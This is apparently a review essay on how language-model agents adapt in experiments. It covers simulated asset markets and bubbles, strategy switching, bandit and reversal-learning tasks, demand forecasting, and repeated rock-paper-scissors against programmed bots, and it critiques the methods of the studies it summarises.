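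Even a real disposition effect would be a fixed rule, like win-stay, lose-shift, and not a sign of strategy switching.

### Prompts that enlarge or shrink bubbles

Ouyang and Sui then changed the instructions for every agent in the market. They wrote two prompts for each of 20 mechanisms from the research on bubbles, one encouraging the mechanism and one discouraging it. The results seem to be average prices, not the mechanism scores described in the text, because the baseline is 16.96 for all 20 mechanisms and the scores run only from 0 to 1.

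| Mechanism | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following momentum rather than fundamentals | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Loss aversion | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Herding | 17.1 | 16.5 |

Only four of the 20 encouraging prompts clearly raised the price. Telling agents to chase trends made a large difference, while telling them to follow the crowd made almost none. Encouraging loss aversion brought the price down nearly to 14.

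The agents changed strategy because their instructions gave them a new rule, regardless of how much the old one had earned. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can set an agent's trading rule, but not that agents would find a better one by themselves. This effect also complicates any test of switching, because one sentence in the instructions may influence an agent more than many rounds of results.

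### Why the same models gave different prices

The choice of models explains part of the gap between the two experiments, since the two worst performers in 2026 were not in the earlier one. But it can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o went from almost no mispricing to an error of 4 or 5 units.

The most obvious differences in the instructions should have made bubbles smaller in Ouyang and Sui's markets, not larger. Ouyang and Sui told the agent that it was "rational" and that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Henning and colleagues gave the dividend, the interest rate and the buyback price and left the agent to work out the share's value. They added that other traders might not decide well and that the agent might need to adapt. The 2026 markets were also ten periods shorter, which brought the buyback at 14 closer and should also have reduced bubbles.

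Two other differences could have enlarged the booms. Ouyang and Sui's published prompt showed only the last three periods, while Henning and colleagues' earlier prompt supplied the market history from the start. In such a short record, a recent rise may look normal. Henning and colleagues also limited how far an order could be from the last price (20% for the human traders), which slows a boom. Ouyang and Sui's prompt required only that the price be above zero.

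Chance is a third possible explanation, because Henning and colleagues ran just three markets of each kind. One of their three mixed markets formed a bubble, although all three had the same instructions. A provider may also have updated its model between the experiments. Running GPT-4o with each prompt, history length and order limit would show which of those three matters.

The type of market also matters. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language model agents converge on the competitive price less well than people do in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers. In the standard version of that market, each trader knows only its own costs or values, so it can't calculate the right price before trading starts, whereas Henning and colleagues' agents could.

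### Agents that choose between two trading styles

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, released by Zeping Li, Guancheng Wan and colleagues in February 2026, directly records when an agent changes strategy, which none of the markets above do. In each simulation, 32 agents traded five American stocks, including Microsoft and Caterpillar, over the 253 trading days of 2024. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or Qwen2.5-72B. They traded at real historical prices, which their orders could not move, so the number of agents using a trading style did not affect how well it worked, unlike in a heuristic switching model of a market.

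Each agent traded in one of two styles, technical or fundamental, and half started with each. The style determined which figures the agent saw before its daily decision to buy, sell or hold. Technical traders saw prices, trend indicators, volatility and trading volume. Fundamental traders saw company accounts, such as debt and free cash flow. Each day the program also prompted the agent for the decision it would make under the other style and tracked the results in a second account, which did not affect the real one. The agent therefore had a running record of what the other style would have earned, which most experiments leave out.

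Every ten trading days, or about 25 times a year, the agent decided whether to switch trading styles and gave a reason. The prompt listed the agent's holdings and cash, the average profit of the other style, the number of agents using each style, and the agent's personality traits. It also included an instruction to maximise profit.

However, a single style can include different trading rules. The program would record no switch if a technical trader bought after price rises in March and sold after them in June.

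Li and colleagues tested whether agents' switching matched four ideas from behavioural finance. They turned each idea into a trait, gave half the agents a strong version and half a weak one, and scored how each agent switched.

| Trait | Predicted behaviour | How an agent is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Stays in its style after losses | Average fall in return over the reviews at which it stayed, with rises counted as zero |
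| Herding | Joins the more popular style | Average share of agents using the other style when it switched |
| Sensitivity to wealth differences | Switches when the other style has earned more | Average lead of the other style when it switched, with deficits counted as zero |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Moves to the fundamental style when prices stray from value | Total mispricing at switches to the fundamental style, minus the total at switches away from it |

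For each trait, they used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the 16 agents with the strong version to the 16 with the weak one. The test is based on the share of the 256 possible pairs in which the agent with the strong trait has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The expected share is 50% if the trait makes no difference. The table gives this share, with the p-value in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
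|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84% (0.0003) | 79% (0.002) | 76% (0.004) | 79% (0.002) |
| Herding | 55% (0.33) | 54% (0.34) | 55% (0.31) | 68% (0.04) |
| Wealth differences | 68% (0.04) | 59% (0.19) | 51% (0.45) | 51% (0.48) |
| Mispricing | 61% (0.15) | 48% (0.59) | 47% (0.63) | 51% (0.48) |

Li and colleagues conclude that switching is only partly consistent with theory. Loss aversion had the predicted effect in every model. Of twelve tests of the other three traits, two were significant, both at p = 0.04. If the tests were independent and these traits had no effect, two or more significant results would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

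### Adapting to success or following a persona

The agents had been instructed to show the apparent inertia in the loss aversion result. The strong version of the trait included postponing major switches after losses, while the weak version included cutting losing positions decisively. The test shows that agents given opposite personas got different scores, but not how an agent with no persona would respond to a loss.

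A higher score may not even mean that an agent stayed with its strategy more often, because the score also depends on how much the agent's returns vary. If two agents never switch, but one's returns swing four times as widely as the other's, its score will be four times as high. The loss aversion prompt could have changed the score this way, because it also encouraged agents to sell winners early and hold losers in their daily trading. The score doesn't require an actual loss either, since a fall in return from 5% to 2% counts, but a rise from −5% to −2% doesn't.

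Sensitivity to wealth differences comes closest to the heuristic switching model, but an agent that responds less readily to success can score higher on it. Suppose the style an agent isn't using leads by 1, 2 and 6 points at three reviews. An agent that switches every time scores 3, the average lead, while one that switches only at the 6-point lead scores 6. The score also leaves out every review at which the other style was ahead but the agent didn't switch.

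The weak results for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen are not evidence that these models ignore success. Every agent was told to maximise profit and shown how much the other style had made. If all 32 agents had switched whenever the other style was ahead, the two groups would have had similar scores, and the test would have detected no effect.

The mispricing score has a different flaw. Li and colleagues measure mispricing by how badly a simple valuation formula predicted the share's return over the following 20 days. The agents could not have known that return when they decided.

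In one control run, simulated traders programmed with all four tendencies gave significant results on every trait, so the scores can detect strong effects. In a second, GPT-4o-mini agents without personas were divided into groups at random and gave no significant results. But random groups should not differ however the agents switch strategies, so this control doesn't show whether agents without personas switch based on recent success.

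One example hints at a broad movement between styles. By the review on 6 August, 25 of the 32 agents in that run were technical traders, up from 16 at the start. A fundamental trader then switched too, citing the technical style's better results and its popularity. The technical style was 8,138 ahead in profit, and the agent had strong versions of the wealth and herding traits. Both cues and both traits favored switching, so it's impossible to tell from this case which of them mattered.

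The design could answer the question with a few changes. An experimenter could remove the personas and the popularity counts, pause the simulation at a review, and run it again with the other style's profit set ahead of, level with or behind the agent's own. All the other information would stay the same, since the agent doesn't see the second account's individual trades. If *L* is the other style's lead, the chance of switching could then follow

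P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bL*)))

where *b* measures the response to success and plays the role of the intensity of choice. A strongly negative *a* would mean that the agent usually stays when neither style is ahead. Li and colleagues' published comparisons between groups don't give either number.

### Plans and lessons

In the experiments by Henning and colleagues and by Ouyang and Sui, each agent kept two files of notes, one for plans and one for lessons. The agent could rewrite them after each round, and its next prompt included the new text. The agent states its trading rule in these notes, so a reader can see when its plans change from valuation to trend following, even if it places no orders that round.

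The notes predict trades. Ouyang and Sui counted words related to buying and selling. When the plan leaned towards buying, the agent was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period than when the plan was neutral. They also had a DeepSeek model score the notes from 0 to 1 on the 20 mechanisms. When the price was above 14, the lessons file's score for planning to resell at a higher price rose by 0.21, and its score for following momentum rose by 0.18. The comparison controls for fixed differences between agents, so these increases don't simply come from some agents always writing more about momentum.

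The apparent switch from valuing the share to buying to resell during the boom follows partly from how the second strategy is defined, since an agent can hardly plan to resell an overpriced share unless the share is overpriced. A single rule, such as "buy below 14, and above 14 buy only while the price is rising", would also produce notes about value at one time and momentum at another.

The agents' lessons may partly reflect the researchers' questions. After the practice rounds, Ouyang and Sui asked each agent whether it had bought above the fundamental value or sold below it, and told it to write rules for itself. An agent that then wrote "never buy above 14" may have been responding to the question, regardless of how much its practice trades had earned.

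Keeping notes can also change how long an agent follows a rule. If the agent copies its plan from round to round, it may keep a rule that has stopped working, which could look like a failure to respond to results. If it leaves a rule out when rewriting its notes, it may drop a rule that never failed, which could look like a response to results.

Ouyang and Sui call the notes a causal driver of trading, but an agent's reading of the price history could produce both a note and the next order. An experimenter could test this by giving two copies of an agent the same market history and holdings, then replacing one copy's plan with a plan for the opposite strategy. If both copies still placed the same orders, the plan was not driving them. A second pair of copies, with identical notes but different recorded profits, would test whether success changes the strategy.

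## Repeated individual choices with uncertain payoffs

A trading agent that drops a losing strategy may be reacting to its loss, to the price, or to what other traders did. A task with no other player removes most of this ambiguity. The simplest is the bandit task, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In the reversal version, the better option changes partway through without notice. Psychologists have long used both tasks with people, so language models can be compared with human results and existing learning formulas.

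### Learning from payoffs and repeating a choice

The basic learning rule keeps an estimated value for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff:

new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves. At α = 1 only the latest payoff counts, and at α = 0 the value never changes. An option that the agent didn't choose keeps its old value. The chance of choosing an option rises with its value. If the agent chose X last time, its chance of choosing X over Y again is

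P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*V*<sub>X</sub> − *V*<sub>Y</sub>) − κ))

Here β has the same function as the intensity of choice in the heuristic switching model, and κ is a bonus for repeating the last choice regardless of its payoff.

Suppose one agent learns but has no habit (α = 0.5, β = 3, κ = 0), and another has a habit but does not learn (α = 0, κ = 1.5). All values start at 0. Both agents choose X in the first three rounds and receive rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

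| Round | Payoff of X | Learner's new value of X | Learner's chance of X next | Repeater's chance of X next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 75% | 82% |

If an agent then chooses X in round 4 too, its choices in rounds 2 to 4 have a probability of 56% under the learning formula and 55% under the habit formula, which is too close to tell the two agents apart. A long run of bad payoffs would distinguish them. If X pays nothing in the next four rounds either, the learner's chance of choosing X falls to 52%, while the repeater's stays at 82%. The learner still doesn't prefer Y, because it has never tried Y. A fitted formula needs κ because learning and habit can produce such similar choices.

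### Settling on one option early

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main task, one of five buttons paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain prompt listing the past rounds, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. The only set-up that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average payoff, and room to reason before answering. The same set-up without the summary failed.

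An agent that settles early may still be responding to success. Consider a program that presses each button once and then always presses the one with the best average reward. It responds only to success, and it fails in much the same way. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first press 87% of the time. When both happen, the best button's average is zero and another button's average stays above zero, so the program never returns to the best button. This happens in 35% of runs (0.40 × 0.87), and later bad luck can cause other runs to fail too.

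Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, distinguished this greediness from a habit of repeating frequent choices. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the larger two tried 65%, with hardly any new ones after round 10. The researchers then wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times, regardless of its payoffs. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, so it was mostly copying. The largest did so only 14% of the time and usually chose the button with the best payoffs so far, so at least in this test, learning from success replaced copying as the model grew.

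The larger commercial models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* also tended to stick with one option. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 completed 200 runs per condition, each with 100 choices between two planets, and answered with a single letter and no visible reasoning. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, people in an earlier experiment divided their choices about evenly, but at temperature 0 each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of its runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of losses, or about twice per run.

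These agents did respond to payoffs at the start. They nearly always visited planet X first, yet DeepSeek's choices across all runs were split about equally between X and Y, so in many runs it must have left X early and stayed on Y. A few early results apparently determined which planet the agent settled on in each run.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* attributes the stubbornness to slow learning (α between 0.09 and 0.22) and almost deterministic choice. But the fitted formula had no repetition bonus (κ), and it capped β at 5. With payoffs of 0 and 1, the value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time stays near 0.25. Even with β at the cap, an agent that valued one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 would leave the better one 22% of the time, so the formula can't produce a rate of 3%. Adding a repetition bonus or raising the cap could close the gap, and the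 paper suggests testing for repetition.

When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the three models chose the better one in 95% to 98% of rounds at temperature 0. People were less consistent in a similar 30-round task in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026). They chose the better option, which gave a reward 75% of the time on average, in 81% of rounds. The comparison favors the models, though, because the better planet was X, which they visited first anyway.

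### What reasoning changes

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted one formula to people and language models on the same two tasks. The formula has terms for value, repetition and how uncertain each option is. The uncertainty term separates deliberately trying a little-known option from choosing at random. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

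In the easier task, each of two options had a fixed average payoff for ten rounds. People chose the option that had paid best so far 89% of the time, and the models did so 84% to 96% of the time. Without reasoning, the models chose more randomly than people and were less drawn to uncertain options. Reasoning generally brought them closer to people, and o3-mini with a high reasoning setting chose less randomly than people and was more drawn to uncertain options. The two averages typically differed by much more than the noise in a single payoff, so trying each option once was often enough to find the better one, and settling early was usually right.

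The harder task had four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The averages started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and were pulled towards 50, so the best option early on might not stay the best for long. Measured against always choosing the best option, the 31 people lost less than the models. People chose the option that looked best at a fairly steady rate, whereas the models chose it increasingly often until about round 50 and adjusted to the drift only later. Reasoning substantially reduced the models' losses, bringing those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to people's, but even the reasoning models rarely sought out uncertain options.

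People tended to repeat their previous choice in both tasks. When Zhang and colleagues simulated choosers with parameters set to match people in the drifting task, the bonus for repeating a choice was equivalent to about 5.4 points of payoff. With four otherwise equal options, that bonus raises the chance of repeating the previous choice from 25% to about 45%. The language models showed no consistent tendency of this kind. A language model that stays with an option is therefore not necessarily behaving less like a person.

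In a bandit task, each choice both earns a payoff and gathers information. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, then named the biased one. The 46 people were right in about 61% of games, about the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini, and not far below the 67.8% that perfect play achieves. Extended reasoning reduced models' losses from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from sampling the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Several reasoning models interpreted their evidence as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at deciding what to sample.

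### Good news and bad news

A learner might also update at different rates after payoffs that are better or worse than expected. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports learning rates of 0.87 for better payoffs and 0.10 for worse ones in a language model that saw only the payoffs of its own choices. At these rates, if an option valued at 0.5 pays 1 and then 0, its value rises to 0.94 and then falls only to 0.84, so the agent has little reason to switch. People showed the same bias less strongly.

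But *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly seems to favour good news when researchers fit fixed learning rates to its choices. A correct learner gives each new payoff less weight as evidence accumulates. If an agent simply averages its payoffs, the eleventh moves its estimate by only 1/11 of the difference between that payoff and the current estimate. Such an agent switches less and less over time, as does one that gives bad news too little weight.

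Other models in another task gave more weight to bad outcomes. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 draw cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks gave high immediate payoffs but lost in the long run because of large penalties. All five models outscored the 120 people on the same task, and in the fitted formula all except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. They also had higher "learning rates", but in that formula a high rate means that old outcomes keep their weight, which is close to the opposite of a high α in the basic rule.

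### When the better option changes

People can quickly leave a failing option when the feedback is clear. In the reversal task of *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, where a missed reward always means that the options have swapped, people switched after 96% of unrewarded rounds.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, responded only weakly to a reversal despite being trained on records of human choices. In some runs it never left the option that had stopped giving rewards. A formula in the same paper that only repeats earlier choices predicted individual choices reasonably well, because most choices in such a task are repeats, but it can't adapt to a reversal when it plays on its own.

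In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents play 25 psychological tasks themselves, including bandit tasks, and scored each choice by the probability that a network trained on human data assigned to it. Giving agents more memory raised their scores, but mainly by making their choices more predictable. If people choose X 80% of the time, an agent that always chooses X scores higher than one that matches people by choosing it 80% of the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent switches away from an option when people would.

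Changing a rule is closer to switching strategies than choosing a different option is. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, players match items to cards by colour, shape or number and are told only whether they were right. After eight correct answers in a row, the matching rule changes without notice. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 outscored people. However, the models seem more rigid, because most of their errors came from keeping the old rule, while most of people's errors did not.

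Even a perfect player makes one error by keeping the old rule each time the rule changes, because only that error reveals the change. The player must then guess between the two remaining rules and is wrong half the time. Perfect play would therefore produce about twice as many errors from keeping the old rule as from anything else, much like the pattern Li and colleagues found in most models.

Zeng and Wang (2026) designed a stricter test in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. Players learned whether "left" or "right" was correct for each of four nonsense words, and then all four answers reversed at once. An agent that infers the reversal can correct the other three answers after a single error, while one that learns word by word has to get each one wrong first. People inferred the reversal in significantly more sessions than the language models,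 which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and larger open models did so more often than smaller ones. In the sessions that showed this inference, accuracy right after the first error was over 90% for people and about 80% for the models. These figures are similar partly because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on that answer.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), agents scheduled meetings with three interchangeable groups of tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice. Ye scored agents by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 because it tended to call several groups at once, not because it kept using broken tools. An agent that always calls two groups scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if one of those groups always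 works. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 in runs without the second change and 0.27 in runs where the first group started working again. The second change did lower DeepSeek V4 Pro's score, which was 0.82 without it and 0.41 with it.

Ye then gave the agents a win-stay, lose-shift rule, telling them to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5 rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely changed. The stronger models could evidently follow the rule but didn't adopt it unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rarely switched in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), where agents could abandon a goal for a better one. It did so in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once per run.

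Training may explain some of these differences. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models trained on games played by an ideal reasoner at first switched after failures about as often as that reasoner did. Further training that rewarded success made them more decisive. When switching was rare to begin with, though, a training run near the borderline between learning to switch and not learning to taught a model to switch for every rule or for none, and some models needed four to eight times as much training to learn to switch. Such training could easily leave two models of similar ability with different habits.

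### Forecasting demand and ordering stock

Managers also have to decide how much the latest result should count. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine business experiments with 11 language models, none of them reasoning models. In one experiment, players forecast the next day's demand from past demand. A smoothing factor measures how strongly they react to the latest demand, just as α measures the reaction to the latest payoff in the basic learning rule.

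In the stable condition, changes in demand are temporary noise, so the best forecast does not change in response to the latest error. In the unstable condition, most changes last, so the forecast should follow demand closely.

| Forecaster | Stable | Unstable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
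| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

If the last forecast was 500 and demand turned out to be 600, the best new forecast in the stable condition is still 500, but people raise theirs to 559 and GPT-4 raises its to 516. In the unstable condition, the best forecast is 594, and people go to 589 and GPT-4 to 533. Like people, the models overreact to noise and underreact to lasting change. But they react less than people in both conditions, which makes their forecasts better than people's in the stable condition and worse in the unstable one. Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 adjusted to the type of environment slightly more than people did.

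The ordering experiments are harder to interpret. In these, a seller must order stock before knowing demand and throws away whatever is left. People typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nine of the 11 models made both errors. People also tend to chase demand, ordering more after a day when demand was high. In one experiment, each item costs 1 and sells for 2, and daily demand is the sum of three dice, so ordering 10 or 11 is best every day, regardless of the previous day's demand.

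To detect demand chasing, a researcher would check whether each order moves from the previous one towards the latest demand. The average order isn't enough, because a seller who always orders 10 or 11 and one who always orders yesterday's demand both average about 10.5. The small reactions in the forecasting task suggest that these models would chase less than people, but the two tasks differ enough that this is only a guess.

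### Choosing an option and choosing a rule

In a bandit task, the experimenter supplies the options, and the agent needs to track one number for each. In a forecasting task, an agent that wants to replace trend following has to think of another rule, work out what it would have predicted in past rounds, and compare the errors. An agent could therefore be excellent at bandit tasks without ever attempting to find a better forecasting rule.

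Bandit agents often fail because they don't try enough options, but a forecaster can score a rule on past prices without using it. Poor exploration in a bandit task is therefore no reason to expect an agent to keep a bad forecasting rule. Card sorting is closer to rule switching, but it has only three rules, and they are visible on the cards.

An experiment could connect the two kinds of task by disguising forecasting rules as options, as Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra did with their investment funds. A language model agent could choose between two such funds in one run and make its own forecasts in the same simulated market in another. If it switched to the better fund but kept forecasting with the worse rule, its difficulty would be in coming up with rules or scoring them, not in responding to success.

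## Repeated games against programmed opponents

The best move in a game depends on what the other player does, so if that player is also learning, even the experimenter may not know what the best move was. Many researchers therefore have language model agents play against a bot, a short program that follows a fixed rule. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a bot might follow rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock in 90% of rounds. A player who works this out can win about 90% of rounds, compared with about 33% for one who chooses at random. How quickly the win rate rises from 33% towards 90% measures how fast the player adapts, but not what method it uses to adapt.

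### Three explanations of a player's next move

The simplest explanation is win-stay, lose-shift, in which the next move depends only on the latest result.

In fictitious play, the player assumes that the opponent will make each move as often as it has so far, and chooses the move with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff of *j* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>* × π(*j*, *k*)

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is the share of past rounds in which the opponent played *k*, and π(*j*, *k*) is the payoff from playing *j* against *k*.

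In experience-weighted attraction, Camerer and Ho's learning model, the player keeps a score for every move and updates all the scores after each round:

new score of *j* = φ × old score of *j* + *w<sub>j</sub>* × π(*j*, opponent's actual move)

The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for the move the player made and δ for the others, and φ sets how much of the old score carries over. The player is more likely to choose moves with higher scores. The full version also adjusts for the player's experience.

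Suppose a win pays 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player has chosen rock three times, against scissors, paper and paper, so it has won once and then lost twice. With φ = 1, the explanations give these scores:

| Explanation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | | | | Paper or scissors |
| Received payoffs only (δ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rock |
| Missed payoffs count half (δ = 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | Scissors |
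| Missed payoffs count fully (δ = 1) | 1 | −1 | 6 | Scissors |
| Fictitious play | 0.33 | −0.33 | 2 | Scissors |

The fictitious play scores are the δ = 1 scores divided by three, the number of rounds, so both formulas give the same moves the highest scores, even though only fictitious play involves a prediction.

None of these formulas beats the cycling bot, because it plays each move a third of the time and its overall frequencies don't help predict its next move. To beat it, a player has to keep separate records for different situations. A player that predicts the bot needs only three records, one for what follows each of the bot's moves, and could start winning as early as the fifth round. A player that learns from payoffs can also win if it keeps separate scores for each situation, but if it distinguishes situations by both players' last moves, it has to learn 27 scores across nine situations.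 With δ = 0, it also has to try each move in a situation to learn what that move earns there. Very fast learning is therefore a sign of prediction, or at least of attention to missed payoffs.

### A habit that looks like adaptation

Earlier models could sometimes predict an opponent's moves without acting on the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between two options, although it could predict the alternation when asked. It played better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, GPT-4 kept defecting after a single defection by the other player.

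*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in rock-paper-scissors: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The paper classifies each move relative to the player's previous one. An upgrade beats the previous move (rock to paper), and a downgrade loses to it (rock to scissors). Each model played three 50-round games against each of two bots. One bot repeats its move after a win and upgrades after a loss. The other downgrades after a win and repeats its move after a loss. Both follow their rule 80% of the time and choose at random after a tie.

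The table gives wins minus losses per game. The last two rows are calculated from the bots' rules.

| Player | Bot that repeats after a win | Bot that downgrades after a win |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| A player who knows the bot's rule | about +30 | about +30 |
| A player with a fixed habit | about +4 | about −6 |

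The player with a fixed habit downgrades after 60% of its losses and picks the other two moves equally often after the rest. After wins and ties, it chooses at random. Although it never learns, its results are close to the models' averages against both bots. Zheng and colleagues report that many of the models downgraded after more than 60% of their losses, and that this rate hardly changed between the two bots.

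Downgrading after a loss works against the first bot but backfires against the second. Suppose the player's rock has just lost to paper. The first bot will probably play paper again, so a downgrade to scissors wins. The second will probably drop from paper to rock, which beats scissors. Someone who saw only the games against the first bot could conclude that the models had worked out its rule. DeepSeek-R1's results are close to those of a player that downgrades after every loss, which are about +9 against the first bot and −22 against the second. Results for a single model are imprecise, however, because a random player's average over three games typically differs from zero by about 3.

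People did adjust, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot than against the first. This is the right response because the second bot usually repeats its losing move. But they still finished only about 6 wins ahead out of a possible 30. They also differed more from each other than the models did, with some using win-stay, lose-shift and others doing the opposite.

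### Fifteen bots and newer models

Models released later in 2025 did much better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with 411 people from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. In November and December 2025, each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots.

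Seven of the bots follow fixed rules 90% of the time. Four of these respond to their own last move or the player's, two respond to whether they won, lost or tied, and the hardest one's response also depends on how it changed its move the last time. The other eight adapt by looking for patterns in the player's moves, predicting the next one and playing whatever beats it.

| Bots | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 |
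|---|---|---|---|
| Four simplest fixed rules | Well above chance | Well above chance | Above people, below the best possible |
| Two rules based on the last result | Near chance | Near chance | Well above people |
| Hardest fixed rule | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Two hardest adaptive bots | Below chance | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

The three stronger models won more often than people mainly because they approached the best possible win rate sooner, though people eventually reached a similar rate. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B would have done better by choosing at random.

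GPT OSS 120B's win rate against the fixed-rule bots fell as the game went on, even though the model had more evidence each round. Wang and colleagues suspect that it can't make good use of a long history. By the last round, its prompt lists 299 earlier rounds. An experimenter could test this by showing the model only the latest 20 rounds. If the decline disappeared, prompt length would be the likely cause.

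The comparison with people is not quite even. The models were given the complete list of past moves and results in every round, while people saw the latest result and had to remember the rest. The models were also instructed to "consider the opponent's strategy", which encourages them to predict it. The written record and this instruction may account for some of the models' speed and, along with the models being newer, may help explain why they did so much better than the ones Zheng and colleagues tested. The improvement over older models is large in any case. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fan and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play over ten rounds, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

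### Programs that predict the players' moves

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find out how the players chose their moves. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Each program receives the player's last move, the opponent's last move and the payoff, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next move. The first program gave every move the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes, and AlphaEvolve kept programs that predicted the moves better or were simpler.

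For people and for each model, Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program that predicted new games almost as well as the best one. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for guessing.

| Part of the program | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores for the player's moves | Separate for each pair of last moves | Same as people | Same as people | One per move |
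| Also updates moves the player didn't make | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record of the opponent | How often it makes each move | What it plays after each of its moves | What it plays after each pair of its moves | How often it makes each move |

All the programs learn from payoffs, much like the basic value-learning rule for bandit tasks, and all keep some record of the opponent. The programs for the three stronger models keep a more detailed record than the program for people, and Wang and colleagues attribute the models' higher win rates to this difference. A player can detect the cycling bot's pattern by recording what follows each move, but not by counting how often the bot plays each one.

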